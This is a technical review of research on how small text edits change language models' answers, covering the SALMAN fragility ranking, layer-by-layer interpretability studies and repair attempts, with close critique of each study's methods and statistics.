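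Random edits may instead affect longer inputs less, which would explain why Joshi's GPT model was more robust on medical abstracts than on tweets. But the two datasets also involved different tasks. A fairer test would vary text length within one task, with the number of edits fixed in one condition and the rate of edits fixed in another.

With decoders, output length matters too. In *Exact on Paper*, it predicted flips from changes in serving software almost as well as the margin did, with an AUC of 0.88. Each token a model writes is another chance to depart from the original answer. If every token had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of doing so, a 50-token answer would change about 5 per cent of the time and a 1,000-token answer about 63 per cent. Long answers also tended to contain smaller margins, so the two predictors mostly identify the same items. It is not clear whether output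 length predicts flips equally well for text edits, which can affect the answer from its first token.

Answers are most likely to change between right and wrong on questions near the limit of a model's ability, but a harder test won't necessarily show a larger fall in accuracy. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), paraphrasing lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy by 10 percentage points on an easy set of science questions but by only 6 or 7 on a harder set. Before the edit, its accuracy was 84 per cent on the easy set and 75 per cent on the harder one. The easy set therefore had more correct answers that could become wrong and fewer wrong answers that could become correct, so its accuracy could fall further even if individual answers were no more likely to change.

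A feature that reliably predicts instability may not cause it. Alam's models were much less consistent on questions whose supplied extract lacked the evidence for the answer. For ten of these questions, Alam substituted an extract of the same length that contained the evidence. The share of cases in which a model's answer varied fell from 26.7 to 20.8 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. Ten questions are too few to rule out a benefit, but the result doesn't support the idea that the missing evidence caused the instability.

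## Can fragile inputs be ranked from a model's internal representations?

Finding the smallest edit that changes an answer can take thousands of model runs per input, and the result holds only for one kind of search. In *SALMAN*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose a way to rank inputs by fragility without editing them. It measures the distances between inputs at the start and end of the model, and treats an input as fragile if its distances to similar inputs change greatly. The same procedure works for encoders such as BERT and decoders such as GPT-2 and Llama. It seems to find some inputs whose internal representation moves unusually far after an edit, but the experiments don't establish that it predicts which answers a small edit will change.

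### How the score works

The method takes a whole dataset and a model, and goes through five steps:

1. It runs each input through the model and reduces the first layer's attention output to a single vector, a weighted average over the tokens. It does the same at the last layer, so each input has two vectors.
2. It builds two graphs, one for each layer. Every input is a point, linked to the k inputs with the nearest vectors, where k is between 10 and 70. Links between more distant vectors are weaker, and a pruning step removes links that add little to the structure.
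3. It measures the distance between neighbouring inputs in each graph by their effective resistance.
4. It divides the last-layer distance by the first-layer distance. This ratio, γ, is called the distance mapping distortion.
5. It combines an input's ratios into one score.

Effective resistance treats every link as an electrical resistor. If three inputs form a chain and each link has a resistance of 1 ohm, the resistance between the two ends is 2 ohms. If four inputs form a square, opposite corners are also two links apart, but current can flow along two routes, so the resistance is only 1 ohm. Two inputs therefore count as close when many short routes connect them. In matrix form, the resistance between inputs p and q is

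R(p, q) = (e_p − e_q)ᵀ L⁺ (e_p − e_q)

where e_p is a vector with a 1 in position p and zeros elsewhere. L is the graph's Laplacian matrix, which has the total weight of each input's links on the diagonal and minus the weight of each link elsewhere. L⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which stands in for an inverse because L doesn't have one. The ratio and the score are then

γ(p, q) = R_last(p, q) / R_first(p, q)

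score(p) = the average of γ(p, q)³ + γ(p, q)⁻³ over the neighbours q of p

Suppose an input has three neighbours with ratios of 2, 1 and 0.5. The first contributes 8 + 0.125, the second 1 + 1, and the third 0.125 + 8, so the score is 18.25 / 3, or about 6.08. If the model had preserved all three distances, the score would be 2, the lowest possible value. Because the ratios are cubed, one extreme neighbour can raise the score more than many mild ones. An input with one ratio of 3 and nine ratios of 1 scores 4.5, while an input with ten ratios of 1.5 scores 3.7.

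*SPADE* (Cheng, Deng and colleagues, 2021), which shares two authors with SALMAN, had already applied the ratio to images. It scored each image by how far the model spreads nearby inputs apart, because a small change to such an input may also have a large effect. SALMAN adds the inverse term, which accounts for distant inputs that end up close together. On RTE, a test of whether one text follows from another, ranking by the largest stretch alone barely separated the inputs ranked as robust for BERT from those ranked as fragile, with average similarities after an edit of 0.928 and 0.919. Including the inverse widened the gap to 0.941 against 0.909, but it made almost no difference on film reviews.

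The calculation is fast. It took about 11 minutes for the 67,000 training items of SST-2, the film-review dataset, and 1.7 hours for the 393,000 sentence pairs of MNLI.

### Do high-scoring inputs move further?

Cheng and colleagues tested the ranking on the 1 per cent of inputs with the lowest scores and the 1 per cent with the highest. They deleted, inserted or swapped pieces of text, and measured the cosine similarity between the vectors of the original and edited versions. A similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

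| Model | SST-2, lowest scores | SST-2, highest scores | MNLI, lowest scores | MNLI, highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.9911 | 0.8711 | 0.9902 | 0.9410 |
| RoBERTa | 0.9992 | 0.9895 | 0.9993 | 0.9926 |
| DistilBERT | 0.9955 | 0.9404 | 0.9971 | 0.9650 |
| ALBERT | 0.9959 | 0.8279 | 0.9953 | 0.8709 |
| GPT-2 | 0.9990 | 0.9153 | 0.9993 | 0.9904 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.9867 | 0.9160 | 0.9925 | 0.9842 |

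The high-scoring group moved further in all twelve comparisons. For BERT on SST-2, the two similarities correspond to angles of about 8 and 29 degrees, and for GPT-2 to about 3 and 24. The figures don't show which model is more robust, because typical similarities between vectors differ from model to model. (The paper gives GPT-2's size as 1.5 billion parameters, but its later results list 12 layers, which is the number in the 124-million version.)

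SALMAN also did better than two simpler rankings, one by the size of the inputs' vectors and the other by a Jacobian, which measures how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in the input. The table shows how much more similar the original and edited vectors were for inputs ranked robust than for inputs ranked fragile, using GPT-2 and edits made with the software library spaCy. A negative value means that the vectors of the inputs ranked fragile changed less.

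| Ranking | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Vector size | −0.0033 | 0.0020 |
| Jacobian | −0.0001 | 0.0149 |
| SALMAN | 0.0209 | 0.0265 |

Neither alternative to SALMAN was useful on SST-2, but on MNLI the Jacobian produced a gap more than half as large as SALMAN's. The comparison omits the most obvious alternative, which is ranking inputs by the model's confidence in its answer.

Text length may explain part of SALMAN's success. Cheng and colleagues matched the edits in the two groups by Levenshtein distance, which counts single-character changes. Three such changes alter a two-word text far more than a 20-word one, and SST-2's training items include many short phrases cut from reviews. If short phrases tend to get high scores, they would move further even if SALMAN had detected only that they were short. The gap between the groups was smaller on MNLI for all six models, which fits this explanation,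 although the two datasets differ in other ways. Comparing texts of equal length would show whether length is responsible.

The test also doesn't cover the 98 per cent of inputs in between. A score that identified a few unusual inputs and ordered the rest at random could pass it. On a dataset where 10 per cent of answers flip, the top 1 per cent of inputs can account for at most a tenth of the flips.

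### A moved vector is not a changed answer

These experiments mainly measure how far a vector moves, but an answer flips only if the movement shifts the scores by more than the margin. SALMAN does not account for the margin. A review that the classifier labels with great confidence can move 29 degrees and keep its label, while a borderline review can lose its label after moving 8 degrees.

It is unclear whether the models in this test produced any sentiment labels that an edit could change. The paper names the general pretrained versions of BERT and the other models, and describes no fine-tuning for this part of the work. Without fine-tuning, BERT has no trained layer for labelling a review as positive or negative.

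Cheng and colleagues also measured how far small edits shifted GPT-2's output probabilities on SST-2, but they didn't compare how many answers changed in the fragile and robust groups. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.19 for the fragile group and less than one millionth for the robust group. A divergence of 0.19 doesn't necessarily mean that the answer changed. For a classifier with two labels, it could mean that the probability of the chosen label fell from 99 to 79 per cent, which leaves the answer unchanged, or from 80 to 50 per cent, which leaves the two labels tied.

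Some distortion is useful. "A superb cast" and "a dreadful cast" probably have similar vectors at the first layer, and a good sentiment classifier should move them far apart by the last. It should also bring together positive reviews of very different films. SALMAN counts both changes as distortion, so a high score may belong to an input that the model handles well. The score can't distinguish useful distortion from harmful distortion because it doesn't use the correct labels.

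A more convincing test would apply the same typos and synonyms to inputs from the whole ranking and count how often a fine-tuned classifier's prediction flips. It could then compare how well SALMAN, the margin and text length predict which inputs flip. For decoders that write out their answers, it would also need repeated runs of the unedited inputs.

### The score depends on the other inputs

An input's SALMAN score depends on its distances to other texts in the dataset, so adding or removing texts can change the score even when the model and the input stay the same. Before using SALMAN to check whether a new prompt is fragile, a developer has to choose a collection of texts to compare the prompt with.

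The neighbours are also a rough substitute for edited versions of the input. *SPADE* argues that γ approximates the model's gradient when two inputs are very close. A misspelled copy of a review will usually be close to the original, but the nearest other review in the dataset may be about a different film, so how the model handles that pair may reveal little about how it handles a typo.

The choice of k also matters. For GPT-2 on MNLI, Cheng and colleagues set k to 50 for simple edits, 70 for edits made with spaCy and 20 for edits made with TextAttack, another software library. They don't explain how they chose these values, and since the ranking involves no edits, one would expect a single ranking for each model and dataset. If they chose the values after seeing which gave the best results, the gaps in the tables overstate how well the ranking works.

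For GPT-2 on SST-2, the fragile group's divergence was 0.111 with k at 15, 0.099 at 20 and 0.192 at 30, while the robust group's stayed close to zero. The groups differed at all three values tested, but the size of the difference depended on k. The main results report the figure for k = 30, where the fragile group's divergence was largest.

The scale of the vectors could also affect the ranking. An input whose ratios are all 0.5 scores 8.1, and one whose ratios are all 1 scores 2, so the first counts as more fragile. If all last-layer vectors were twice as long, every ratio would be four times as large, because the links' resistances depend on squared distance. The first input would still score 8.1, since its ratios would be 2, but the second would score 64 and rank as more fragile, even though the inputs' relative positions hadn't changed. The paper doesn't describe any step that puts the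 two layers on a common scale.

Effective resistance itself may be a poor measure of distance in large datasets. von Luxburg, Radl and Hein (2010), in *Hitting and commute times in large graphs are often misleading*, proved that in large, well-connected graphs the resistance between two points u and v approaches

R(u, v) ≈ 1/d_u + 1/d_v

where d_u is the number of links at u, or their total weight if the links are weighted. Between the two neighbourhoods there are so many routes that current flows almost freely, and only the links right next to u and v still hold it back. The distance then reveals how crowded each point's surroundings are, but not how far apart the two points lie. In their simulations about 1,000 points were often enough for this to happen, and the effect was stronger when the vectors had many dimensions. SST-2 has 67,000 training items, and BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions.

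If SALMAN's graphs behave this way, γ depends only on how well connected each of the two inputs is. Two reviews with 20 equally weighted links each at the first layer and 10 each at the last would have γ = (1/10 + 1/10) / (1/20 + 1/20) = 2, wherever they were in the graph.

The result may not fully apply to SALMAN, because it requires the number of links per point to grow with the size of the graph and the graph to have no severe bottlenecks. SALMAN's graphs have few links per input, and pruning removes some of them. *Effective Resistances and Commute Times in Sparse Random Geometric Graphs* (Rupchin, 2026) finds that in sparse graphs of randomly placed points, the equivalent distances still carry information about the points' positions as well as their numbers of links. Those graphs are idealised, so the finding may not hold for text vectors.

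Cheng and colleagues compared resistances before and after pruning on three standard graph datasets. With the lightest pruning, which kept between 68 and 80 per cent of the links, the correlations were 0.90 to 0.96. Light pruning therefore preserves resistance fairly well, but this doesn't show whether the resistances reflected similarity before pruning. It would be easy to check whether ranking the inputs by their number of links alone does as well as SALMAN. If it does, the more elaborate calculation is unnecessary.

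### Earlier rankings of single inputs

Raina and Gales ranked single texts by the smallest edit that changes a classifier's answer, and trained a detector to predict fragile texts from a model's vectors. Two years later, Cheng and colleagues described SALMAN as the first work to propose a robustness ranking of individual inputs for language models, and said they had no direct competitor to compare it with for that reason. The earlier work shows that this claim is too broad. SALMAN has a stronger claim to novelty in using one procedure for both BERT-style models and large decoders, without searches or labels.

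The older method has an important advantage because it measured success by whether a search could change the answer. Raina and Gales also compared their detector with the model's confidence, a comparison missing from SALMAN's tests.

The weak agreement between searches also limits what SALMAN can achieve with a single ranking. If two searches rank inputs by fragility in almost unrelated orders, no third ranking can agree closely with both. If the two orders have a correlation of 0.1, a ranking that correlates equally with each can reach at most about 0.74. SALMAN might capture some general tendency of an input to be fragile, but it can't replace information about the kind of edit.

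### Giving fragile inputs more weight in training

A ranking of inputs can be useful in training even if it predicts flips poorly. Cheng and colleagues used their ranking to give fragile examples more weight in training, so that the model learned more from them. In the simpler version, the weight falls steadily from 1 for the highest-scoring example to 0 for the lowest. In the other version, the most fragile quarter can receive a weight of 2, the most robust 5 per cent receive almost no weight, and the weights in between fall in steps from 1 to 0.

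They combined the second version with *ROSE*, a defence from Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2022). ROSE runs each example through the model twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and measures how much the two outputs disagree. Its first-order version then updates only the parameters that have little influence on the disagreement. An ensemble version also avoids parameters whose updates are unusually abrupt.

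The table shows the accuracy of the base version of RoBERTa on AdvGLUE, a set of texts edited by 14 attack methods and checked by people. The first three columns of results come from Jiang and colleagues and are averages over five training runs.

| Task | Test items | Ordinary fine-tuning | ROSE, first-order | ROSE, ensemble | ROSE with SALMAN weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 148 | 24.05% | 37.67% | 39.36% | 41.22% |
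| Does one text follow from another? (RTE) | 81 | 28.15% | 35.49% | 38.02% | 40.75% |
| Does a text answer a question? (QNLI) | 148 | 27.43% | 44.19% | 39.59% | 48.02% |

The weights appear to raise first-order ROSE's accuracy on AdvGLUE by 3.6 to 5.3 points, with no loss of accuracy on unedited text. The test sets are so small that this amounts to four to six more correct answers per task. The gain is 1.9 to 3.8 points over the better of the two ROSE versions on each task. Accuracy improved on all three tasks, which is mildly encouraging, but the paper doesn't report how many training runs produced the new figures. Accuracy on film reviews is still below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, because AdvGLUE consists of texts chosen to fool models.

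Cheng and colleagues very probably took their baseline results from the earlier paper, since their six figures for ROSE without weights, three on edited text and three on clean text, match its published five-run averages to two decimal places. If so, differences in software or settings could account for some of the gain. The training objective may also have changed. ROSE uses the disagreement between the two outputs only to choose which parameters to update, whereas the formula in *SALMAN* adds it to the error that training minimizes. If the software followed that formula, the comparison tests the new objective as well as the weights.

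The same question arises with ordinary fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues report large gains in relative robustness, the score on edited text divided by the score on clean text, for BERT and GPT-2 on film reviews and on CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if a sentence is grammatical. On CoLA, BERT's ratio rose from 0.34 to 0.72 with the last word removed, and GPT-2's rose from 0.10 to 0.47 with the nouns removed. But all 32 baseline values are identical to those published by Neerudu and colleagues, who had downloaded their BERT models ready-made. So Cheng and colleagues probably compared newly trained models with models that other people had trained, with unknown differences in settings.

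Some of the new ratios are also hard to believe. With the weights, GPT-2's ratio on film reviews after character changes was 1.02, compared with 0.86 in the baseline, which would mean GPT-2 classified misspelled reviews slightly better than clean ones. On CoLA, removing words often changes the correct answer, so a higher ratio isn't always an improvement.

The evidence that the weights keep a model closer to its pretrained state is somewhat better. For GPT-2, the paper gives validation accuracies for both kinds of fine-tuning that don't appear in the earlier study, so both versions were probably trained for this paper. It compares each version with the pretrained model using CKA, which is 1 when two models arrange a set of inputs in the same way and 0 when the arrangements are unrelated. At the last layer, the weights raised CKA from 0.56 to 0.73 on CoLA and from 0.15 to 0.20 on film reviews,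 but only from 0.346 to 0.348 on RTE. Staying close to the pretrained model may help a classifier cope with unfamiliar text, but it isn't a measure of robustness to edits.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the ranking. Giving some examples a weight of 2 and others almost none changes how a model learns, whichever examples get the higher weight. A fair control would shuffle the same weights randomly among the examples and repeat the training several times. A second control could assign the weights by the model's confidence, which takes less computation to obtain than two graphs of the whole dataset.

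## What happens inside a model when an edit changes its output?

An edit changes a few token vectors at the model's input, and attention then spreads the change to other tokens, layer by layer. SALMAN's ranking uses only the first and last layers, but other studies follow the change through the layers in between. Some run the clean and edited texts through the model and measure how far the internal vectors differ, which shows where the edit has an effect but not which differences matter to the output. Others get causal evidence by altering something inside the model during a run and checking whether the output changes.

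### Six kinds of edit in GPT-2

Chan and colleagues took 300 passages of at least 128 tokens from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and edited them in six ways. They ran the passages through four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. The passages come without questions or correct answers, so the experiment has no breaks or repairs to count. It uses two other measures of damage:

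- Output divergence is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the output for the clean text into the output for the edited text, divided by the length of the longer output. Identical outputs score 0.
- Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A higher value means that the model found the text harder to predict.

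The table gives averages for the smallest GPT-2. Its NLL on clean text is 3.92, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 2 per cent per token.

| Edit | Output divergence at 5% | Output divergence at 30% | NLL at 5% | NLL at 30% | NLL at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.544 | 0.883 | 6.10 | 7.21 | 6.73 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.514 | 0.796 | 5.91 | 7.19 | 6.96 |
| Random tokens | 0.179 | 0.577 | 4.81 | 8.57 | 10.24 |
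| Random words | 0.205 | 0.569 | 4.67 | 7.38 | 8.56 |
| Synonyms | 0.130 | 0.421 | 4.21 | 5.43 | 6.07 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.111 | 0.387 | 4.37 | 6.02 | 6.93 |

Replacing 5 per cent of characters at random changed the output three times as much as replacing 5 per cent of tokens at random. Much of that gap arises because a word has several characters, so changing 5 per cent of characters damages about 23 per cent of five-letter words. Interpolating between the token results at 5 and 30 per cent gives an output divergence of about 0.47 for replacing 23 per cent of tokens, not far below the 0.544 for replacing 5 per cent of characters.

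Which edits are worst also depends on the measure. At a rate of 30 per cent, random characters change the output most, but random tokens raise the NLL most. The NLL seems to be calculated over the edited text, including the tokens the edit introduced. A token drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary has an average NLL of at least 10.8 (the logarithm of 50,257), however well the model predicts the rest of the passage. At a rate of 5 per cent, these tokens alone would account for at least 0.35 of the 0.89 rise. Including the edited text would also explain why the NLL for random characters drops as the rate rises from 30 to 50 per cent, since one more odd character is less improbable in a text that is mostly gibberish.

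The same rate of editing changed the output much more for some passages than for others. With 5 per cent of the tokens shuffled, output divergence averaged 0.111 with a standard deviation of 0.145. Since divergence can't be negative, the output must have changed little for most passages and a great deal for a few. Chan and colleagues analyse the averages and don't examine how those few differed from the rest.

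### Comparing layers requires matching tokens

To compare the layers, Chan and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA), the measure that appeared earlier in a comparison of pretrained and fine-tuned models. Here it compares one model's vectors for a clean and an edited text. Let A and B hold those vectors at one layer, with a row for each token, after subtracting each column's average. Then

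CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the tokens of both texts have the same pattern of similarities to one another.

CKA's formula pairs rows by position, so an edit that changes the token count misaligns them. If "doctor" in "The doctor is late" is mistyped as "doctro", the tokenizer splits it into "doct" and "ro", which moves "is" from the third row to the fourth. CKA then compares the clean "is" with "ro" and the clean "late" with "is". It would fall even if the model processed every later word exactly as before. Cutting both texts to 128 tokens makes the matrices the same size but doesn't realign their rows.

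Random characters and typos gave the lowest CKA values, and shuffling gave fairly high ones. This ranking doesn't show that misspellings disturb GPT-2's processing most, because edits using characters, typos, words or synonyms can all change the token count, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. This problem doesn't affect their comparison of searched and random tokens at the same positions, where the searched tokens lowered CKA more. Comparing only the unchanged words, each with its counterpart in the edited text, would avoid the problem for typos too.

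Another measure, intrinsic dimension, estimates how many independent directions the token vectors vary in, without pairing the rows. It uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each vector to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The estimate is the number of vectors divided by the sum of log(r₂/r₁). If the second neighbour is always 10 per cent further away than the first, the dimension is about 10.5. Heavy character noise lowered the dimension in GPT-2's early layers, while random tokens raised it. But a larger change in dimension didn't mean worse predictions. With random tokens, the dimension changed more in the GPT-2 models than in the Qwen models, yet at a rate of 30 per cent the GPT-2 models' NLL rose by 0.86 less.

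For encoders, the closest equivalent is *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* by Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025). They used a BERT model fine-tuned to classify film reviews and replaced single tokens with the most similar token in BERT's table of vectors. This keeps the token count the same, so the positions still match. For each of 500 reviews, they picked the five replacements that moved the input vectors least and measured the distance between the clean and edited versions at all 12 layers.

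The average distance grew with depth until the last layer, where it shrank. Conti and colleagues attribute the reversal to fine-tuning, which adapts the last layer to the classification task. This is plausible because a classifier can discard differences that don't affect the label, but the experiment didn't test it. The experiment also measured only distances, not whether the labels changed, and the replaced tokens were mostly punctuation marks and numbers, which seldom decide whether a review is positive. In a separate test, replacing rare words moved the input vectors further than replacing common ones.

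Neerudu and colleagues report that the layers most affected by edits vary between models and tasks, although some of the same layers recur. Their CKA figures compare pretrained models with fine-tuned ones, so they don't show how an edit's effect changes from layer to layer.

### Which attention heads carry the damage?

Each layer of GPT-2 has several units, called heads, that perform attention in parallel. The smallest version has 144 heads in total. Chan and colleagues scored each head for known functions, such as copying, in which a head makes the tokens it attends to more probable in the output. Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

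At an edit rate of 30 per cent, heads with high induction scores tended to spread their attention more widely. The correlation ranged from 0.27 for random characters to 0.61 for shuffling. Edits can remove the repetition that these heads detect, which would explain the pattern, but the correlation doesn't show that the wider attention harmed the output.

Activation patching tests a head's effect directly. The researcher runs the model on the clean text, saves one head's output, and substitutes it for the same head's output when running the model on the edited text. If the NLL is 3.9 on the clean text, 8.6 on the edited text and 8.1 after patching, then patching that head has reversed 0.5 of the 4.7-point increase, or about 11 per cent. The inserted vectors have to belong to the same positions, so Chan and colleagues used patching only for random tokens and shuffling, the two edits that preserve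 the token count.

Heads with higher copying scores had higher NLL recovery. The rank correlations were 0.76 for random tokens and 0.64 for shuffling. They fell to 0.73 and 0.51 after controlling for the head's layer and the size of its weights.

The patching is causal evidence that a head's output affects the damage, but the link with copying is still a correlation across heads. Copying heads may recover more because they restore information about the original tokens, or because they influence the output more for some other reason. Chan and colleagues don't claim to have isolated copying as the cause. That would require changing a head's copying while leaving its other functions intact.

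### Is the damage in the spelling or in the tokens?

To separate the effect of changing the tokens from the effect of changing the text, Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, kept the text the same but split it into different tokens from the vocabulary, for example "probable" into "prob" and "able".

Researchers gave OLMo-2-7B, a decoder with published training checkpoints, programming problems that were either misspelled or split into different tokens than usual. At each layer, they measured how far the vector of the prompt's last token moved from its normal value. Under both kinds of change, the average movement shrank over pretraining in the earlier layers, though it never disappeared, and grew at the last measured layer. That layer's vector differs from the previous one only by a normalization step, so the growth may reflect a change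 of scale rather than further processing.

The model learned to treat re-split text as the same text. On the first occurrence of an ordinary passage, its negative log-likelihood (NLL) was about 2.5 per token. When a re-split copy came first, the NLL fell to about 0.06, a typical probability of 94 per cent for the right next token.

Splitting the same text into different tokens still caused failures. On 164 programming problems, the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2-7B failed more often with re-split prompts than with misspelled ones. Jain and colleagues take the gap as evidence that much of a typo's effect comes from the changed text. But the two kinds of edit differed in size. Each typo altered one letter in a selected token of the problem description, while re-splitting could break a selected token into many pieces and made the prompts longer. The experiment shows that changing the tokens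 alone can alter an answer, but not how much of a typo's harm comes from the spelling and how much from the tokens.

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) clarify how a model copes with split words. They split correctly spelled questions into single characters and looked for the original tokens inside three decoders. They counted a token as recovered at a layer if it was among the five vocabulary entries that best matched the vector at any position.

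On easy science questions, Gemma 2 9B recovered up to 96.8 per cent of the original tokens and lost 3.5 points of accuracy. Llama 3.2 3B recovered up to 69.9 per cent and lost 35.8 points. Qwen2.5 7B recovered 53.8 per cent at its best layer but lost only 2.3 points, so peak recovery doesn't explain which models keep their accuracy. Within a family, models that recovered more words in the early layers lost less accuracy, but these models were also larger, and their size may have helped in other ways.

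Two interventions suggest that the recovered words matter. Yang and colleagues removed the part of each character's vector that pointed towards the original word, from a chosen layer to the end of the model. Accuracy fell sharply when they started in an early layer and hardly at all when they started in a late one, though some of that difference arises because starting early disturbs more layers. They also stopped the characters of a word from attending to one another in the first five layers only, and the models recovered fewer words. Word recovery would probably work less well on misspelled text, because the pieces no longer spell the intended word, but the main experiments used correct spelling.

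### Do broken cases look different inside?

No internal signal in these studies reliably distinguishes inputs where an edit changes the model's answer from those where it doesn't. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) made the most direct attempt to find one, using 677 pairs of school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test. The edit changed the characters' names in 341 pairs and the format of numbers in 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". The study counted a pair as broken if the model solved the original problem but not the edited version.

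| Model | All pairs broken | Names changed | Number format changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These are shares of all pairs, including problems that a model got wrong both times, so at least 63 per cent of Mistral's correct answers must have become wrong when the number format changed. Part of the effect could come from scoring, because a model given "5 dollars" may write "18 dollars" where the scoring program expects "18". Han and colleagues don't describe how their program handles units.

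To trace the answers through the layers, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the vector at an earlier layer and gives the token the model would choose if it stopped there. They recorded the first layer at which the original and edited problems led to different tokens. On average, this happened earlier in broken cases:

| Model | Layers | First difference, broken | First difference, others |
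|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 9.1 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 13.0 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 17.2 | 19.5 |

They also calculated the share of the layers after the predictions first differed at which the gap between them widened, and called it the Cascading Amplification Index. If the predictions first differ with 20 layers to go and the gap widens at 12 of them, the index is 0.6. The average was 0.62 for Mistral's broken cases and 0.55 for its others. For Qwen, the averages were 0.50 and 0.47.

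The differences are statistically significant but too small to identify individual cases. The index's AUC was 0.68 for Mistral, 0.59 for Llama and 0.56 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance. Small margins better identified answers that flipped after a change in serving software, with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.89, but that is a different kind of disturbance from a text edit. Computing the index also requires running the model on the edited problem, so it can't identify fragile inputs in advance.

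The mix of edits may account for some of the difference. Number edits made up about 70 per cent of Mistral's broken cases but only a third of the unbroken ones. If changing a number's format makes predictions diverge earlier than changing a name does, broken cases would diverge earlier on average even if the layer where they diverge did not affect which problems broke. Comparing broken and unbroken cases within each kind of edit would settle this. As Han and colleagues acknowledge, tracing only the answer token can also miss the original mistake, because a model may make it in an earlier step of written reasoning and then state the resulting answer consistently.

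*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* also compared typos that led to wrong answers with typos that didn't. Models had to name the word for a definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". The study looked for typo neurons, the 0.5 per cent of neurons that responded most strongly to a typo compared with both the clean word and a correctly spelled word split into as many tokens. For each Gemma 2 model, it then took 100 definitions that the model still answered correctly after a typo and 100 that it got wrong.

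All three sizes of Gemma 2 had more typo neurons roughly 20 to 40 per cent of the way through their layers for definitions they answered correctly than for those they got wrong. In their earliest layers, the two larger models had more typo neurons for the definitions they got wrong. The researchers suggest that the neurons in the 20 to 40 per cent range help the model use the wider context to work out the intended word.

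Switching off the typo neurons only partly supported this explanation. In the smallest Gemma 2, accuracy on misspelled definitions fell from 86 to 73 per cent, while switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 87. But accuracy on clean definitions fell even further, from 100 to 84 per cent, so these neurons do more than handle typos. The experiment also switched off typo neurons in all layers at once, so it doesn't test whether the ones in the early middle layers are what kept the model's answers correct despite typos.

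The programming experiment adds a reason to doubt that any one signal will be enough, because problems differed in whether success survived small changes to the tokens. Jain and colleagues looked at five problems for which only 1 to 13 of 256 re-split prompts led to a working program. Starting from those prompts, they merged neighbouring tokens one pair at a time and kept each merge if the program still worked. This produced 374 more successful prompts for one problem and 34 and 51 for two others, but none for the remaining two, where every merge they tried led to a program that failed.

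### Can changing the inside repair the answer?

Han and colleagues also tried to restore the correct answers that edits had changed, using activation patching on 60 cases per model. They took the model's vectors for the original problem and substituted them, one layer at a time, into its run on the edited problem at the positions where the two problems differed. This restored the correct answer in 43 cases for Llama, three for Mistral and none for Qwen. They conclude that Llama's failures pass through a narrow set of layers, whereas Mistral's and Qwen's are spread out.

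The result for Qwen is hard to explain that way. If both versions have the same number of tokens, replacing every differing vector before the first layer recreates the original problem, so the model should give its original answer. Patching a layer or two later should still restore many answers. Perhaps the positions didn't match, since "$5" and "5 dollars" can differ in token count, or the patching worked differently from its description. Either would make the contrast between the models less informative.

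Removing a component sometimes restored the correct answer where patching had failed. In 29 of the 60 cases, zeroing the output of a single layer's feed-forward network (the small network that follows attention) made Qwen answer correctly for at least one of the 28 layers. But if each layer had an independent 2 per cent chance of restoring the answer, at least one would do so in 43 per cent of cases, so the removed network need not have caused the error. Some of these answers may have had such small margins that almost any disturbance could change them back.

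Broader repairs mostly failed. The most successful one added a steering vector while the model was running. This vector was the average difference between the model's vectors for original and edited problems. This method corrected 12.2 per cent of Llama's broken answers, 7.2 per cent of Qwen's and 5.2 per cent of Mistral's. Fine-tuning a few selected layers did no better. Han and colleagues had correctly predicted that Llama would be the easiest to repair, but with three models, a random guess would be right one time in three. They also tried rewriting some of Qwen's weights directly, which produced mostly malformed answers and left Qwen with two fewer correct answers overall.
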